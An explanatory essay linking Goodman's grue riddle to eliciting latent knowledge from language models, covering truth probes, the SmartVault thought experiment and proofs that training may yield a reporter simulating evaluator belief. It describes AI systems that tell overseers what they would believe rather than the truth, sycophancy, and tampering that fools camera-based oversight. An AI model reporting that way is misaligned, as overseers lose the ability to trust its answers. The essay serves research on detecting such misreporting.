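# Goodman's New Riddle of Induction and Rival Labelings That Agree on Every Checked Case

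## Goodman's riddle and the search for truth without labels

The new riddle of induction is a problem in the philosophy of science. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman published it in 1946 in a three-page note, *A Query on Confirmation*, and developed it in his book *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Induction is reasoning from observed cases to unobserved ones, such as predicting that the next emerald will be green because all the emeralds observed so far were green. Goodman showed that the same observations support incompatible predictions, depending on which predicate (a descriptive term such as "green") the reasoner extends to unobserved cases. The same kind of problem has since appeared in research that tries to find out what a language model represents as true on questions that people cannot answer reliably themselves.

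### From Hume's question to Goodman's

David Hume asked in 1739 what justifies the step from past regularities to future ones, and concluded that nothing does. Induction's past success can't justify it, because trusting induction on the grounds that it has worked so far is itself an induction. He thought people expect the future to resemble the past out of habit.

Goodman accepted this and thought that nobody should have wanted such an argument. He compared induction with deduction, the kind of reasoning in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. People justify a deduction by showing that it follows the rules of logic. If someone then asks what justifies the rules, they can only point back to the deductions that people accept. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman*, someone who meets an inference that seems valid compares it with the rules. If the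 rules forbid it, she gives up the inference or amends the rules, whichever she trusts less, and carries on until the two fit. John Rawls later named this procedure "reflective equilibrium". A critic could object that a community might settle into bad practice this way. Goodman replied that neither logic nor induction can have anything better.

The remaining question is which inductions are good. Logicians have written down the rules of deduction in great detail, but nobody has a comparable list for induction, as Goodman remarks in a passage quoted in *Goodman's new riddle of induction* (Speaks, 2006).

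An obvious first rule is that a generalization gains support from its instances. In Goodman's example, the fact that one piece of copper conducts electricity is some reason to think that all copper does. But the fact that one man in a room is a third son is no reason to think that the other men in the room are third sons. Both inferences go from one thing of a kind having a property to everything of that kind having it, so neither the grammar nor the logic of the sentences distinguishes them.

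Philosophers call the copper generalization lawlike and the one about the room accidental. Instances of a lawlike generalization support it, and it supports claims about what would happen in circumstances that never arise. For example, if the pebble in my hand were copper, it would conduct electricity. But even if every man in the room is a third son, it does not follow that a stranger who walked in would be one. We could establish the generalization about the room by questioning every man there, but each answer would settle only that man's case and give us no reason to expect the next man to be a third son. The rule must therefore be restricted to lawlike generalizations, and we need to specify which generalizations are lawlike.

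Goodman uses the emeralds to show that this is not as easy as it looks with the generalization about the men, which plainly concerns one particular room.

### Green and grue

Goodman invented the predicate *grue*. A thing is grue if it is examined before time t and is green, or if it is not examined before t and is blue. The time t can be any future moment, such as midnight at the end of this year.

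Suppose a gemologist examined a thousand emeralds before t, found that each was green, and recorded this in her notebook. Each stone is also grue by definition, since it is green and she examined it before t. She could replace "green" with "grue" in every entry, and the entries would all still be true. If a thousand green emeralds support "all emeralds are green", then by the same rule a thousand grue emeralds support "all emeralds are grue" equally well.

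The two generalizations agree about every stone in the notebook but disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t. If all emeralds are green, such a stone is green. If all emeralds are grue, it must satisfy the second half of the definition, so it is blue. By the rule, the gemologist has equally good evidence for two predictions, at least one of which is false.

An emerald does not have to change color to be grue. The examined emeralds were always green, and a grue emerald dug up after t was already blue in the ground. Replacing blue with another color, or t with another date, yields as many rivals as one likes, all in perfect agreement with the notebook.

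Hume doubted all predictions alike, but Goodman's riddle arises even if we grant that past cases are a guide to future ones. According to Speaks, either the argument about green emeralds is as bad as the one about grue emeralds, which amounts to giving up on induction, or there is a relevant difference between them that we need to find. Assuming that nature is uniform does not help until we know in which respects it is uniform, because emeralds that stay uniformly green across t are not uniformly grue, and vice versa. *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction* (2025) presents the emeralds as one instance of the general question of why scientists treat some models as serious candidates and pass over others that the data support equally well. A solution that works only for color words would not answer that question.

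Goodman's earliest version used marbles. Someone draws one marble a day from a bowl for ninety-nine days, ending on VE day in 1945, and every marble is red. Let S be true of any red marble drawn up to VE day and any non-red marble drawn afterwards. All ninety-nine marbles are S, yet nobody expects the hundredth to be S, which would make it non-red. Goodman then removed the date by redefining S as "is red and is not marble 100, or is not red and is marble 100". The evidence fits this definition equally well, and the definition doesn't refer to time or order. A rival predicate can therefore use any property that happens to separate the examined cases from the unexamined ones.

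The same note has a second, numerical example. A machine tosses up one ball a minute, and every third ball is red. Goodman used a theory of confirmation that Carl Hempel and Paul Oppenheim had recently published to compute how confident an observer should be, after ninety-six tosses, that the next three balls will be non-red, non-red and red. If the observer describes the evidence toss by toss, two thirds of the balls were non-red and one third red, and the theory multiplies these frequencies to get 2/3 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 4/27, or about 15 percent. If she describes the same evidence in groups of three, all thirty-two groups had the pattern, and the same prediction gets the highest possible value, 1.

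Goodman anticipated the reply that a reasoner should include everything she has observed, including the order of the balls, which the toss-by-toss description left out. More detail does not solve the problem, because she still has to choose which patterns in the evidence to carry forward. If the ninety-six balls had come in no order at all, treating them as one long block would give the value 1 to the prediction that the next ninety-six will repeat the same jumble exactly. And if the description includes the date of each toss, no future toss can repeat it. Goodman called the predicates that are rightly carried forward *projectible*, but in 1946 he offered no account of what makes a predicate projectible.

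### Why the mention of a time does not settle it

Most people who meet the riddle object that grue is a trick because its definition, unlike that of green, mentions a particular time. In 1947, Rudolf Carnap made this objection more precise. He proposed that only purely qualitative predicates are fit for induction, which excludes "positional" predicates, whose definitions refer to a particular place, time or thing.

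Goodman's answer needs one more invented word. *Bleen* is true of a thing that is examined before t and is blue, or is not so examined and is green. With both words in hand one can define the ordinary colors from the odd ones. A thing is green if it is examined before t and is grue, or is not so examined and is bleen. A thing is blue if it is examined before t and is bleen, or is not so examined and is grue. There are only four cases to consider:

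| | In terms of green and blue | In terms of grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|
| Green thing, examined before t | green | grue |
| Blue thing, examined before t | blue | bleen |
| Green thing, not examined before t | green | bleen |
| Blue thing, not examined before t | blue | grue |

The terms in either column can be used to define those in the other. Someone whose first language had "grue" and "bleen" as its basic color words would need to mention t to explain "green", and would find "green" the suspicious predicate. Whether a definition refers to a time therefore depends on the vocabulary one starts with. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the two languages are symmetrical in syntax and semantics, so no syntactic or semantic test can distinguish them.

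A related solution had already failed in 1946. Confirmation theories at the time required their basic predicates to be logically independent, so "red" and S could not appear in the same system, and no single system produced the conflicting predictions. But a system whose only predicate is S is as admissible as one whose only predicate is "red", and in the S system ninety-nine red marbles confirm that the hundredth is not red.

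The symmetry shows only that no rule based on definitions alone can favor green over grue. The complaint that grue's definition mentions a time therefore fails on its own. Green and grue may still differ in some other respect, such as the nature of the properties, how people tell whether a thing has them, or the history of the words. Goodman chose history, and favored the predicate that people had used more often in past predictions.

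### Models, activations, probes and labels

For decades grue was a philosopher's invention that no actual reasoner would project. But a trained machine learning system may carry over to new cases features that no person would have chosen. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, connected this problem to Goodman through systems that classify images. A change too slight for a person to see can make such a system label a picture of a panda "gibbon" with 99.3 percent confidence. Researchers first took this for a defect caused by memorizing noise. In experiments by Ilyas and colleagues in 2019, however, systems trained only on such altered images classified ordinary photographs well, which suggests that they had learned patterns that people cannot see but that do predict what a picture shows. Buckner asks whether these patterns are nonetheless projectible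 in Goodman's sense or are artifacts of the method, and argues that the field has no theory with which to decide. His cases concern images, and extending the question to text and to truth requires a few more concepts.

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and computes what text is likely to come next. It contains billions of adjustable numbers, called *parameters*, which its developers tune on a large amount of writing until the predictions are good. The model processes its input through a series of layers, each of which produces a long list of intermediate numbers called *activations*. The activations are different for every sentence, even though the parameters stay fixed after training.

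A *label* is an answer that someone attaches to an example from outside, such as "true" for "cats are mammals". A *probe* is a small classifier that reads the activations and outputs an answer. In its simplest form it computes

p = σ(θ · φ(x) + b),

where φ(x) is the list of activations for the statement x, θ assigns a weight to each of them, b is a constant, and σ squeezes the total into a number between 0 and 1, which serves as the probability that x is true. To train a probe in the usual way, a researcher takes statements with labels and adjusts θ and b until p comes out near 1 for the true ones and near 0 for the false ones. The language model itself does not change. The attraction, as *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models* (2023) explains it, is that a probe might locate the truth in the activations even where the model's written output is false or misleading.

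*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) traces probing to Alain and Bengio, who used it on image classifiers, and to Azaria and Mitchell, who in 2023 trained probes to tell whether a statement given to a language model is true. These probes did well on statements like those in their training data, but Levinstein and Herrmann found that they could fail on statements containing the word "not". *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that a probe trained on simple affirmative statements separated true ones from false ones almost perfectly from the fourth layer of the model onward. Between the fourth and tenth layers, the same kind of probe got the negated versions of those statements almost exactly backwards, and the error went away only in the middle layers.

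A statement of the form "x is larger than y" is true exactly when the bigger number comes first, while "x is smaller than y" is true exactly when it comes second. A probe trained only on the first kind may therefore learn the order of the numbers instead of truth. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) reviews probes that Marks and Tegmark published. In a model with 13 billion parameters, a probe trained on "larger than" statements and tested on "smaller than" statements was right 7 percent of the time, roughly what one would expect if it had learned number order. In a model with 70 billion parameters it was right 55 percent of the time, barely better than chance. Probes trained on both kinds of statement reached 97 percent on statements about Spanish and English translations, compared with 49 percent for a classifier that sees only the wording, so the activations must contain something more general than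 word order. But high accuracy on the training statements did not show which probes had found it.

### Why do without correct answers

Researchers found the negation failures because they also knew the right answers to the negated statements. The problem is harder when nobody knows the right answers. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) explain in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* why ordinary training is unreliable in that case. A model that learns to imitate human writing will reproduce common misconceptions. If developers instead reward answers that human raters judge to be true, the model can learn to produce errors that the raters do not catch. Making the model more capable does not solve this, because the problem is what the training rewards.

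In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) showed five people pairs of blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, and asked which was the man's. The answers never contradicted each other, but only 60 percent were right on the test posts, where guessing would give 50 percent. The language model's activations and predictions evidently contained more information about the writers' gender than these answers did. A method that used no human answers got 80 percent accuracy from the model, which matched training on the correct answers and was far higher than prompting a model with the human answers.

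These methods are called unsupervised elicitation, or *label-free truth-finding*. They look for what a model takes to be true without being given correct answers. The phrase "takes to be true" doesn't require a theory of machine belief. Burns and colleagues assume only that a small probe could recover the answers from the activations if it were trained with labels. Without labels, they used the logical relation between a statement and its negation to guide the search. A related approach, easy-to-hard generalization, uses labels only for easy questions, in the hope that the result carries over to hard ones.

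To show that a label-free method works, researchers have to test it on questions whose answers they already have, but the method is only needed for questions whose answers they lack. Wen and colleagues also built a task on which their method was bound to fail. They defined the better of two poems as the one that mentioned the sun, told the model only to judge which poem was better, and got results no better than chance. Their private preference for the sun was not a prominent concept in the model, and without labels nothing pointed to it. Truth may be prominent in a model, but another feature may be more prominent. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a range of label-free and easy-to-hard methods on political statements and found that most identified the speaker's political leaning even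 when the prompt asked for factual correctness. They also list human beliefs among the features that could be more prominent than truth.

In the search for truth without labels, the questions whose answers people have reliably established correspond to the emeralds examined before t, and "is the correct answer" corresponds to green. The counterpart of grue is "is the answer that people would believe after seeing what they can see". The two coincide on every question that people have reliably checked, but differ on some of the others, where people would be fooled. Correct answers to checked questions therefore favor neither, just as green emeralds examined before t favor neither green nor grue. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe two systems for answering questions about a model's predictions, one that reports what the model has worked out and one that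 reports what a human would conclude. They observe that if the human labels contain no mistakes, the two systems behave identically on the whole training set. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* explains in lay terms that this sort of training does not favor an AI that tells the truth over one that tells people what they think is the truth.

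## Truth and "what evaluators would believe" as rival labelings

To compare truth and evaluator belief precisely with green and grue, suppose we have a fixed set of questions, each with the answer "true" or "false". A *labeling* assigns one of these answers to every question. The *truth labeling*, T, gives each question x its correct answer, T(x). The *evaluator-belief labeling*, B, gives x the answer B(x) that the evaluators, the people who grade the model's answers, would believe given what they can see. The *fooled set*, F, contains the questions on which they would believe the wrong answer.

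Because there are only two possible answers, T and B give opposite answers on F and the same answer everywhere else:

B(x) = T(x) if x is not in F, and the opposite of T(x) if x is in F.

T(x) = B(x) if x is not in F, and the opposite of B(x) if x is in F.

Truth and evaluator belief can each be defined as the other with exceptions, and the exceptions are the same in both definitions. Green and grue are related in the same way, and their exceptions are the things not examined before t.

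The analogy with green and grue is weaker in two ways. Green and grue disagree about every emerald that nobody examines before t, but T and B disagree about only some of the unchecked questions, since evaluators will often believe the right answer without being able to establish it. Also, "would believe the wrong answer" already refers to correctness, while "examined before t" does not refer to color. A critic could say that defining T from B and F therefore takes truth for granted. We can avoid this by giving F as a bare list of question numbers, but any two labelings can be defined from each other given a list of where they differ. The symmetry therefore only defeats the argument that T must be the better candidate because only B's definition mentions evaluators, and it gives no reason to prefer B.

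B also depends on who the evaluators are and what they can see. Better evaluators have a smaller fooled set, and if nothing could mislead them, F would be empty and B would be the same labeling as T. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to use this by training a model on judgments from evaluators of varying quality, in the hope that the model will extrapolate to the judgments of an ideal evaluator.

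### The SmartVault

Christiano and colleagues use an imaginary building, the SmartVault, to explain the problem. Its many sensors and mechanical devices protect a diamond from thieves, but they are too complicated for people to operate, so an AI system does it. The system's core is a *predictor*, which takes the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and predicts the footage that would follow. People cannot make sense of the actions, but they can watch the predicted footage and judge whether the diamond looks safe. The system learns to predict these judgments and searches for actions that lead to footage people would approve of.

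Some of those actions may replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The footage would look fine, but the predictor's calculations would have to reflect the theft somehow. Suppose a robber puts a screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. To predict that the camera will then show an empty pedestal, the predictor has to keep track of the missing diamond while the footage still shows it in place.

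The proposed remedy is to attach a *reporter* to the predictor, a second output that uses the predictor's intermediate calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers train the reporter on easy situations, in which a weak AI runs the vault and any tampering is obvious to the people who write the labels. They hope it will also answer correctly in situations that people cannot judge.

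Christiano and colleagues test this hope on a simplified predictor that represents the world as a Bayesian network, a set of variables with arrows showing which depend on which. They assume that people also reason with a Bayesian network, but one with different variables. The predictor might have a variable for what is at each point in space. People might have a single variable for the diamond's location, with values such as "inside the vault" and "in a robber's pack".

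A *direct translator* is a reporter that converts the predictor's variables into human ones. It goes through the points in space, finds the diamond, sets the human variable accordingly and answers from that. A *human simulator* takes only the actions and the footage from the predictor. It then works out what a person who saw them would conclude, and gives that as its answer. The two reporters compare as follows when someone asks whether the diamond is still there:

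| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays and the camera works | A diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes the diamond and the camera works | An empty pedestal | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and tapes a photograph over the lens, with the tape in view | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief takes the diamond and feeds the camera a perfect picture of it | A diamond | No | Yes |

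Only the first three kinds of case occur in training. Training adjusts the reporter's parameters to reduce its *loss*, a number that measures how far its answers are from the labels. The loss depends only on the answers to the training questions, and the two reporters give the same answers to all of them, so their losses are equal. The labels therefore don't determine which of the two reporters gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, produces. Christiano and colleagues also consider ways to collect better data and to penalize the human simulator for its complexity or computing time. For each, they describe a possible case in which it would fail.

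A commenter on the announcement of this work by ARC, the Alignment Research Center, wrote the problem in terms of functions. Let s be the complete state of the vault, Camera(s) the image it produces, and H(s) the answer to whether the diamond is there. Many different states produce the same image, so a person who sees the image has to guess the state behind it, perhaps by choosing the likeliest one. If we write that guess as g(Camera(s)), then

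T(s) = H(s) and B(s) = H(g(Camera(s))).

B must give the same answer for any two states that look the same on camera, but T doesn't have to. F contains the states in which the person's guess about the diamond is wrong.

This assumes that a question has a correct answer even when nobody could find it out. Another commenter argued that if no observation could reveal whether the diamond is there, the answer is ambiguous. Someone on ARC's side replied that we can easily imagine simple worlds in which the diamond clearly stayed in the room although no human action would reveal it. I think the vault case is unambiguous, because a thief either has the diamond or does not. The assumption is less secure for questions whose meaning depends on human judgment, which is why Christiano and colleagues restrict themselves to concrete questions.

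The direct translator also differs slightly from T, because it reports what the predictor has worked out and the predictor may be mistaken. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call an answer truthful if it is correct and honest if it is the one the system considers most probable. For example, a football referee relies on linesmen who are right 99 percent of the time. When he repeats one of their mistakes, he is honest but not truthful. Friedl and colleagues prove that, under some technical assumptions, honest and truthful answers coincide once a system is capable enough and has enough information to settle the question. We can therefore treat the direct translator as T only if the predictor is strong and well informed.

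They also give an example closer to current practice, in which an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or incorrect and a model learns to predict the labels. Even if every label is right, the model may have learned to predict either which code is correct or which code the engineer would call correct. These predictions differ on code with bugs too subtle for the engineer to notice.

### How many labelings fit the checks

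Suppose there are 1,000 questions, and the evaluators have reliably established the answers to 900 of them. They cannot establish the answers to the other 100, and they would believe the wrong answer on 30 of those, so F has 30 members. T and B both score 100 percent on the checked questions, so the checks cannot distinguish them. B would score 97 percent on the full set, but nobody has the answers needed to calculate that.

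Many labelings besides T and B pass every check. Each of the 100 unchecked questions could have either answer, so 2^100 labelings (about 10^30) pass. Most of them are as arbitrary as the versions of grue with different dates and colors.

The count assumes that any labeling is possible, and restricting the possibilities can reduce it greatly. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers a setting in which the evaluation of a case is a weighted sum of its features. With two features, two sufficiently different cases determine both weights, and therefore the evaluation of every other case. In general, the ambiguity disappears if and only if the features of every case are a weighted sum of the features of cases that people understand. But if one of the features is tampering that people cannot detect, its value is zero in every case they understand, so those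 cases cannot determine its weight.

We can also ask what the checks do to someone's confidence. Suppose that before seeing any labels, an observer thinks a reporter is three times as likely to have learned T as B. Bayes' rule says how to update these odds:

odds after the labels = odds before × P(labels given T) / P(labels given B).

Both labelings predict every one of the 900 labels, so the fraction is 1, the odds stay at 3 to 1, and any preference for T has to come from something other than the labels. If the evaluators also established the answers to the 70 unchecked questions that they would get right, the number of labelings that fit would fall from 2^100 to 2^30, or about a billion, but T and B would both still fit and the odds would still be 3 to 1. Only a correct label on a question in F could change the odds, and the evaluators believe the wrong answer to each of those questions.

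Friedl and colleagues prove a general version of this. They call the human simulator an "evaluation simulator" because the grader need not be human. Suppose the grader makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other situations, and the training procedure is indifferent between all systems that perform as well as possible in training. Then the procedure may produce the evaluation simulator, though the theorem does not show how likely this is. The assumption of indifference is strong, because real training procedures tend to find some solutions more readily than others. The theorem does not show whether that tendency favors T or B.

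### When the labels contain mistakes

T and B tie only if every label is correct. Suppose the evaluators were wrong about 9 of the 900 questions because the evidence misled them. These 9 belong to F, although everyone had counted them as checked. B matches all 900 labels, since it gives whatever answer the evaluators believed, and T matches only 891.

To compare the two, we need to allow for the occasional slip. Assume that each label has a 1 percent chance of departing from the labeling that the evaluators are following, independently of the others. Then

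P(labels given B) = 0.99^900, and P(labels given T) = 0.99^891 × 0.01^9.

Dividing the first by the second gives (0.99/0.01)^9 = 99^9, or about 9 × 10^17. The labels favor B by that factor, so the observer who began at 3 to 1 for T should now put the odds at about 3 × 10^17 to 1 for B.

A single error that B predicts multiplies the odds in B's favor by 99, which turns 3 to 1 for T into 33 to 1 for B. This is true even though a 1 percent noise rate leads us to expect 9 errors in 900 labels if T is right, because under T those errors could have occurred anywhere, whereas B predicts exactly which 9 labels will be wrong. Astral Codex Ten makes the same point without the arithmetic, noting that after one wrong label, "tell the truth" no longer fits all the examples, but "tell what the questioner thinks is the truth" still does.

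The cause of the errors matters. If the evaluators had believed the right answers but pressed the wrong key nine times, the labels would differ from both T and B in the same nine places, and the odds would not change. Friedl and colleagues distinguish noisy mistakes, which nobody can predict, from learnable ones. They prove that if the grader makes learnable mistakes in training, every system that gets the highest possible score on the training objective is the evaluation simulator, because such a system cannot disagree with the grader even once. Their result is certain, whereas the calculation above gives only very long odds.

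Another labeling fits the 900 labels perfectly, as B does. It agrees with T everywhere except on the 9 mislabeled questions, where it copies the evaluators' mistakes, so it would be right about all 30 of the unchecked questions that B gets wrong. But there are about 10^21 ways to choose 9 exceptions from 900 questions, and the only reason to choose these 9 is to fit the labels. B produces the same 9 exceptions from a general rule about what people believe. The patched version of T therefore looks more like grue than B does, and our usual reluctance to accept arbitrary exceptions favors B.

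This is less worrying the more strongly training favors T to begin with. An initial preference of a million to one would survive three such errors, but not a fourth. Christiano and colleagues expect that if training did favor the direct translator on perfect data, it would still do so despite a small number of errors, and they suggest several ways to keep the number small. Developers could penalize an answer only when a person is confident that another answer is clearly better. They could use a second AI to point out how a label might be wrong, so that people abstain when in doubt. They could also look for the few examples that have an unusually large influence on the reporter, and relabel or discard them. Christiano and colleagues think an error rate of one in a billion may be achievable with enough care.

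They note that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is more pessimistic about very capable systems, because the best way to predict a case's label will always involve the person who assigned it. But even removing all the errors would only return the observer to the original 3 to 1.

### Training without labels

Label-free methods have an advantage here because label errors cannot bias their training toward B. But researchers face the same tie when they try to determine what such a method has found.

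Suppose a label-free method searches a model's activations and returns a probe that answers all 1,000 questions. The researchers compare its answers with the 900 they know. A probe for T and a probe for B would both score 900. If the answer key contains the 9 mistakes, B still scores 900 but T scores 891, so researchers who keep the probe with the higher score will keep the wrong one. Training without labels changes which probe the method is likely to return, but the test still cannot distinguish the two.

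*The Geometry of Truth* (2023) raised the same doubt about earlier probes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a probe that finds only a correlate of truth still shows that the activations carry information about truth, and that not all correlations are spurious. This is a fair defense of probing as a way to learn whether a model has any relevant information, but it helps less in choosing between T and B, which correlate perfectly on every question the researchers can score.

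The alternatives researchers worry about are often close to B. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) suggests that a label-free probe might track how commonly people hold a belief, or what a person mentioned in the text would believe. To explain a drop in accuracy, Canavan and colleagues hypothesize that sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, is more salient to a language model than punctuation or grammatical tense, which would make label-free methods more likely to find it instead of truth.

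There is also some evidence in the other direction. In Wen and colleagues' experiment with blog posts, the label-free method was far more accurate than the human annotators at identifying each author's gender. If it had found only the annotators' beliefs, it would have done about as badly as they did. The researchers could tell the difference because they had a record of the correct answers, which the annotators could not see. No such record exists for the questions that make label-free methods necessary.

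### How evaluator belief differs from grue

Evaluator belief is a real regularity, unlike grue, which is an artificial predicate that no natural process sorts stones by. People draw conclusions from evidence in fairly predictable ways, and the cases that mislead them share features, such as a hidden cause. A system could therefore learn from examples what kinds of things fool people and apply this to new cases.

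Training to predict human text also strongly pushes a language model to learn what evaluators would believe. What people write depends on what they believe, so a model that predicts their text well needs to represent their beliefs, including the false ones. Christiano and colleagues observe that in practice a predictor will already need a good model of human behavior, which the reporter could reuse. They think this is almost inevitable if the two are trained together, but their argument does not depend on it, since a reporter could also learn to simulate people from scratch.

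Truth also helps predict text. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) trained a very small language model on data in which true statements tended to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. A model that can distinguish the two kinds of text can better predict the rest of a passage. The small model first memorized individual facts, then learned over a longer period to separate true statements from false ones, which lowered its loss. The researchers found a similar pattern in full-sized language models.

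This helps explain why a model would represent truth at all, but it may not favor T over B where the two differ. If nearly everyone is wrong about something, careful writers will repeat the mistake alongside many true statements. A model that learns from which statements appear together could therefore group the mistake with the truths. The SmartVault's predictor is better placed to separate T from B because it learns from camera footage, and an undetected theft can affect later footage whatever people believe.

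The two cases also differ in whether waiting helps. Someone who wants to know whether emeralds are green or grue can wait until after t and dig one up. Waiting does not help with a question in F, because evaluators who examine it with the same evidence will believe B's answer and record it as the truth.

*Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011) says of grue that if we define our basic concepts "against the grain of the world", we should not be surprised when the world becomes awkward to describe. This is a reasonable complaint about grue, but human belief is part of the world that a language model has to describe. The arguments that grue is artificial or useless for prediction therefore do not carry over to B. People regularly predict what others will believe, often correctly.

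## Favoring the predicate with the better track record

Goodman appealed to the history of predicates in the last chapter of *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast*. People have often seen that some things of a kind were green and concluded that the rest were green too, but nobody has drawn such conclusions with "grue". Goodman called this advantage *entrenchment*. When two hypotheses fit the evidence equally well but make conflicting predictions, he would keep the one whose predicates are better entrenched.

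### How the rule works

People *project* a hypothesis, in Goodman's sense, when they adopt it after checking some of its instances but before checking the rest. A predicate's entrenchment depends on how often people have projected hypotheses that contain it. Discussing a predicate does not add to its entrenchment. Philosophers have written a lot about grue (the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions a 1994 bibliography of the riddle with more than 300 entries), but they do not use the predicate to predict the color of anything.

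Entrenchment belongs to a way of grouping things, so a predicate's track record also includes projections of any other predicate that applies to exactly the same things. "Green" and the German "grün" therefore share one record, and a new word for all and only the green things would share it too.

A hypothesis is *supported* if observers have found positive instances, *violated* if they have found a counterexample, and *exhausted* if no instances remain to check. "All the men in this room are third sons" is exhausted once someone has questioned every man, since nothing is left to predict. Entrenchment matters only for hypotheses that are supported, unviolated and unexhausted. If two of these conflict, the one with much better entrenched predicates *overrides* the other.

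A hypothesis is *projectible* if it meets the three conditions and better entrenched hypotheses override all its rivals. It is *unprojectible* if it fails any of the conditions or a rival overrides it. But sometimes two conflicting hypotheses meet the conditions and nothing overrides either of them. Goodman called such hypotheses *nonprojectible*.

The gemologist's thousand emeralds support both the green hypothesis and the grue one and violate neither. Neither is exhausted, because some emeralds remain unexamined. Both hypotheses contain "emerald", so only "green" and "grue" need to be compared. "Green" has a far longer record, so the green hypothesis overrides the grue one and the variants that use other dates and colors.

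A counterexample would refute the green hypothesis no matter how entrenched "green" is. A blue emerald examined before t would refute both hypotheses, since it would be neither green nor grue.

This answer avoids the symmetry that defeated Carnap's proposal. Someone who grew up speaking of grue and bleen would describe the same history of human predictions in different words, and she could still work out that most people had projected green.

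The rule can fail to decide between two hypotheses. Suppose that over the last eight weeks a shop was closed every Monday and open every other day, and that it rained only on those Mondays. "The shop closes on Mondays and only then" and "the shop closes on rainy days and only then" both fit, but they conflict about a dry Monday. People have projected both "Monday" and "rainy" many times, so neither hypothesis overrides the other. Most of us would still bet on Monday, because we know that shops often have a fixed closing day. Goodman's theory allows for this sort of background knowledge through a provision he introduced to deal with new predicates.

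### Predicates without a record

Goodman let new predicates inherit entrenchment from a *parent*, so that a rule rewarding long use would not exclude every new term, including the useful ones that scientists introduce. A parent is a predicate that applies to whole groups of things, including the group that the new predicate picks out. For example, "bagful of marbles from this stack" is a parent of "marble in bag 12". If people have often made predictions about the bagfuls in the stack, "marble in bag 12" inherits some entrenchment even though nobody has opened bag 12.

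Parent predicates also allow more general hypotheses. Suppose someone has emptied several bags and found that some held only black marbles and others only white ones. She then draws a black marble from bag 12. She could infer little about the rest from that marble alone, but the earlier bags support the hypothesis that every bag in the stack is uniform in color. Together with the black marble, this hypothesis implies that all the marbles in bag 12 are black. Goodman called such a hypothesis an *overhypothesis*. "Shops here have a fixed closing day" is an overhypothesis that favors Monday over rain.

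A new scientific term can gain acceptance in the same way. When physicists first described uranium as radioactive, "radioactive" had no record of projection, but neither did a rival such as "radioactive if examined before t and inert otherwise". People had already found that samples of one chemical element resemble each other in many other ways, which supported the hypothesis that all uranium is radioactive. A new term is harder to establish when it conflicts with an old one, because the rule keeps the old hypothesis until an observation contradicts it. This may delay the acceptance of a good idea, but scientists can shorten the delay by testing a case where the two hypotheses predict different results.

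Kemp, Perfors and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Learning overhypotheses with hierarchical Bayesian models*, used a statistical model of the marbles to explain how someone acquires an overhypothesis from data. At the model's lowest level, each bag has its own proportion of black marbles. The next level describes the whole stack with two numbers: β is the average proportion of black marbles across the bags, and α measures how mixed the individual bags are. When α is near zero, almost every bag is a single color. The learner starts with weak expectations about α and β and updates them together with its estimates for the individual bags.

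If α and β were known, the expected proportion of black marbles in a new bag after one black draw would be

(αβ + 1) / (α + 1).

A learner that has seen no other bags and takes α = 1 and β = 1/2 gets 0.75. After ten all-black and ten all-white bags, the learner has good evidence that α is very small. With α = 0.02, for example, the formula gives 0.99, the same figure Kemp and colleagues report for their full model. If the earlier bags had all been about one quarter black, α would be large, and α = 20 would give only 0.29. One marble is therefore much stronger evidence about a new bag when each earlier bag held a single color than when the earlier bags were mixed.

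People reason in a similar way. In a 1983 experiment by Nisbett and colleagues, participants imagined meeting one brown-skinned, obese member of an unfamiliar island tribe. They concluded that most of the tribe was brown-skinned but gave a much lower estimate for obesity, often explaining that members of a tribe share a skin color but vary in weight. The model produced the same pattern after receiving data on twenty invented tribes that fit this explanation.

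Small children can also learn overhypotheses. Smith and colleagues (2002) spent eight weeks teaching 17-month-olds the names of four made-up kinds of object, using two examples of each kind that had the same shape but differed in size, color and texture. The researchers then showed the children an object of a new kind and asked which of three others belonged with it. The children chose the one with the same shape 70 percent of the time, and 65 percent of the time in a repetition. Guessing would give about 33 percent. Children of that age do not normally favor shape in this way.

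The model also shows which data are useful. Suppose a learner can draw 64 marbles. If she takes 32 from each of two uniform bags, she learns a lot about those bags but little about the stack. Drawing two from each of 32 bags is the best way to learn that bags are uniform. If she draws one from each of 64 bags, she learns nothing about uniformity, because she never sees two marbles from the same bag.

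A learner can be surer of the general pattern than of any single bag. If 22 of the 32 pairs contained one marble of each color, she could conclude that bags are usually mixed without knowing the proportions in any of them. *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology* (2026) suggests that this effect, the "blessing of abstraction", helps explain how people learn so much from so little data. Some learners may lack it, such as the models in *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026), which learn from sequences and retrieve remembered examples without acquiring the overhypothesis.

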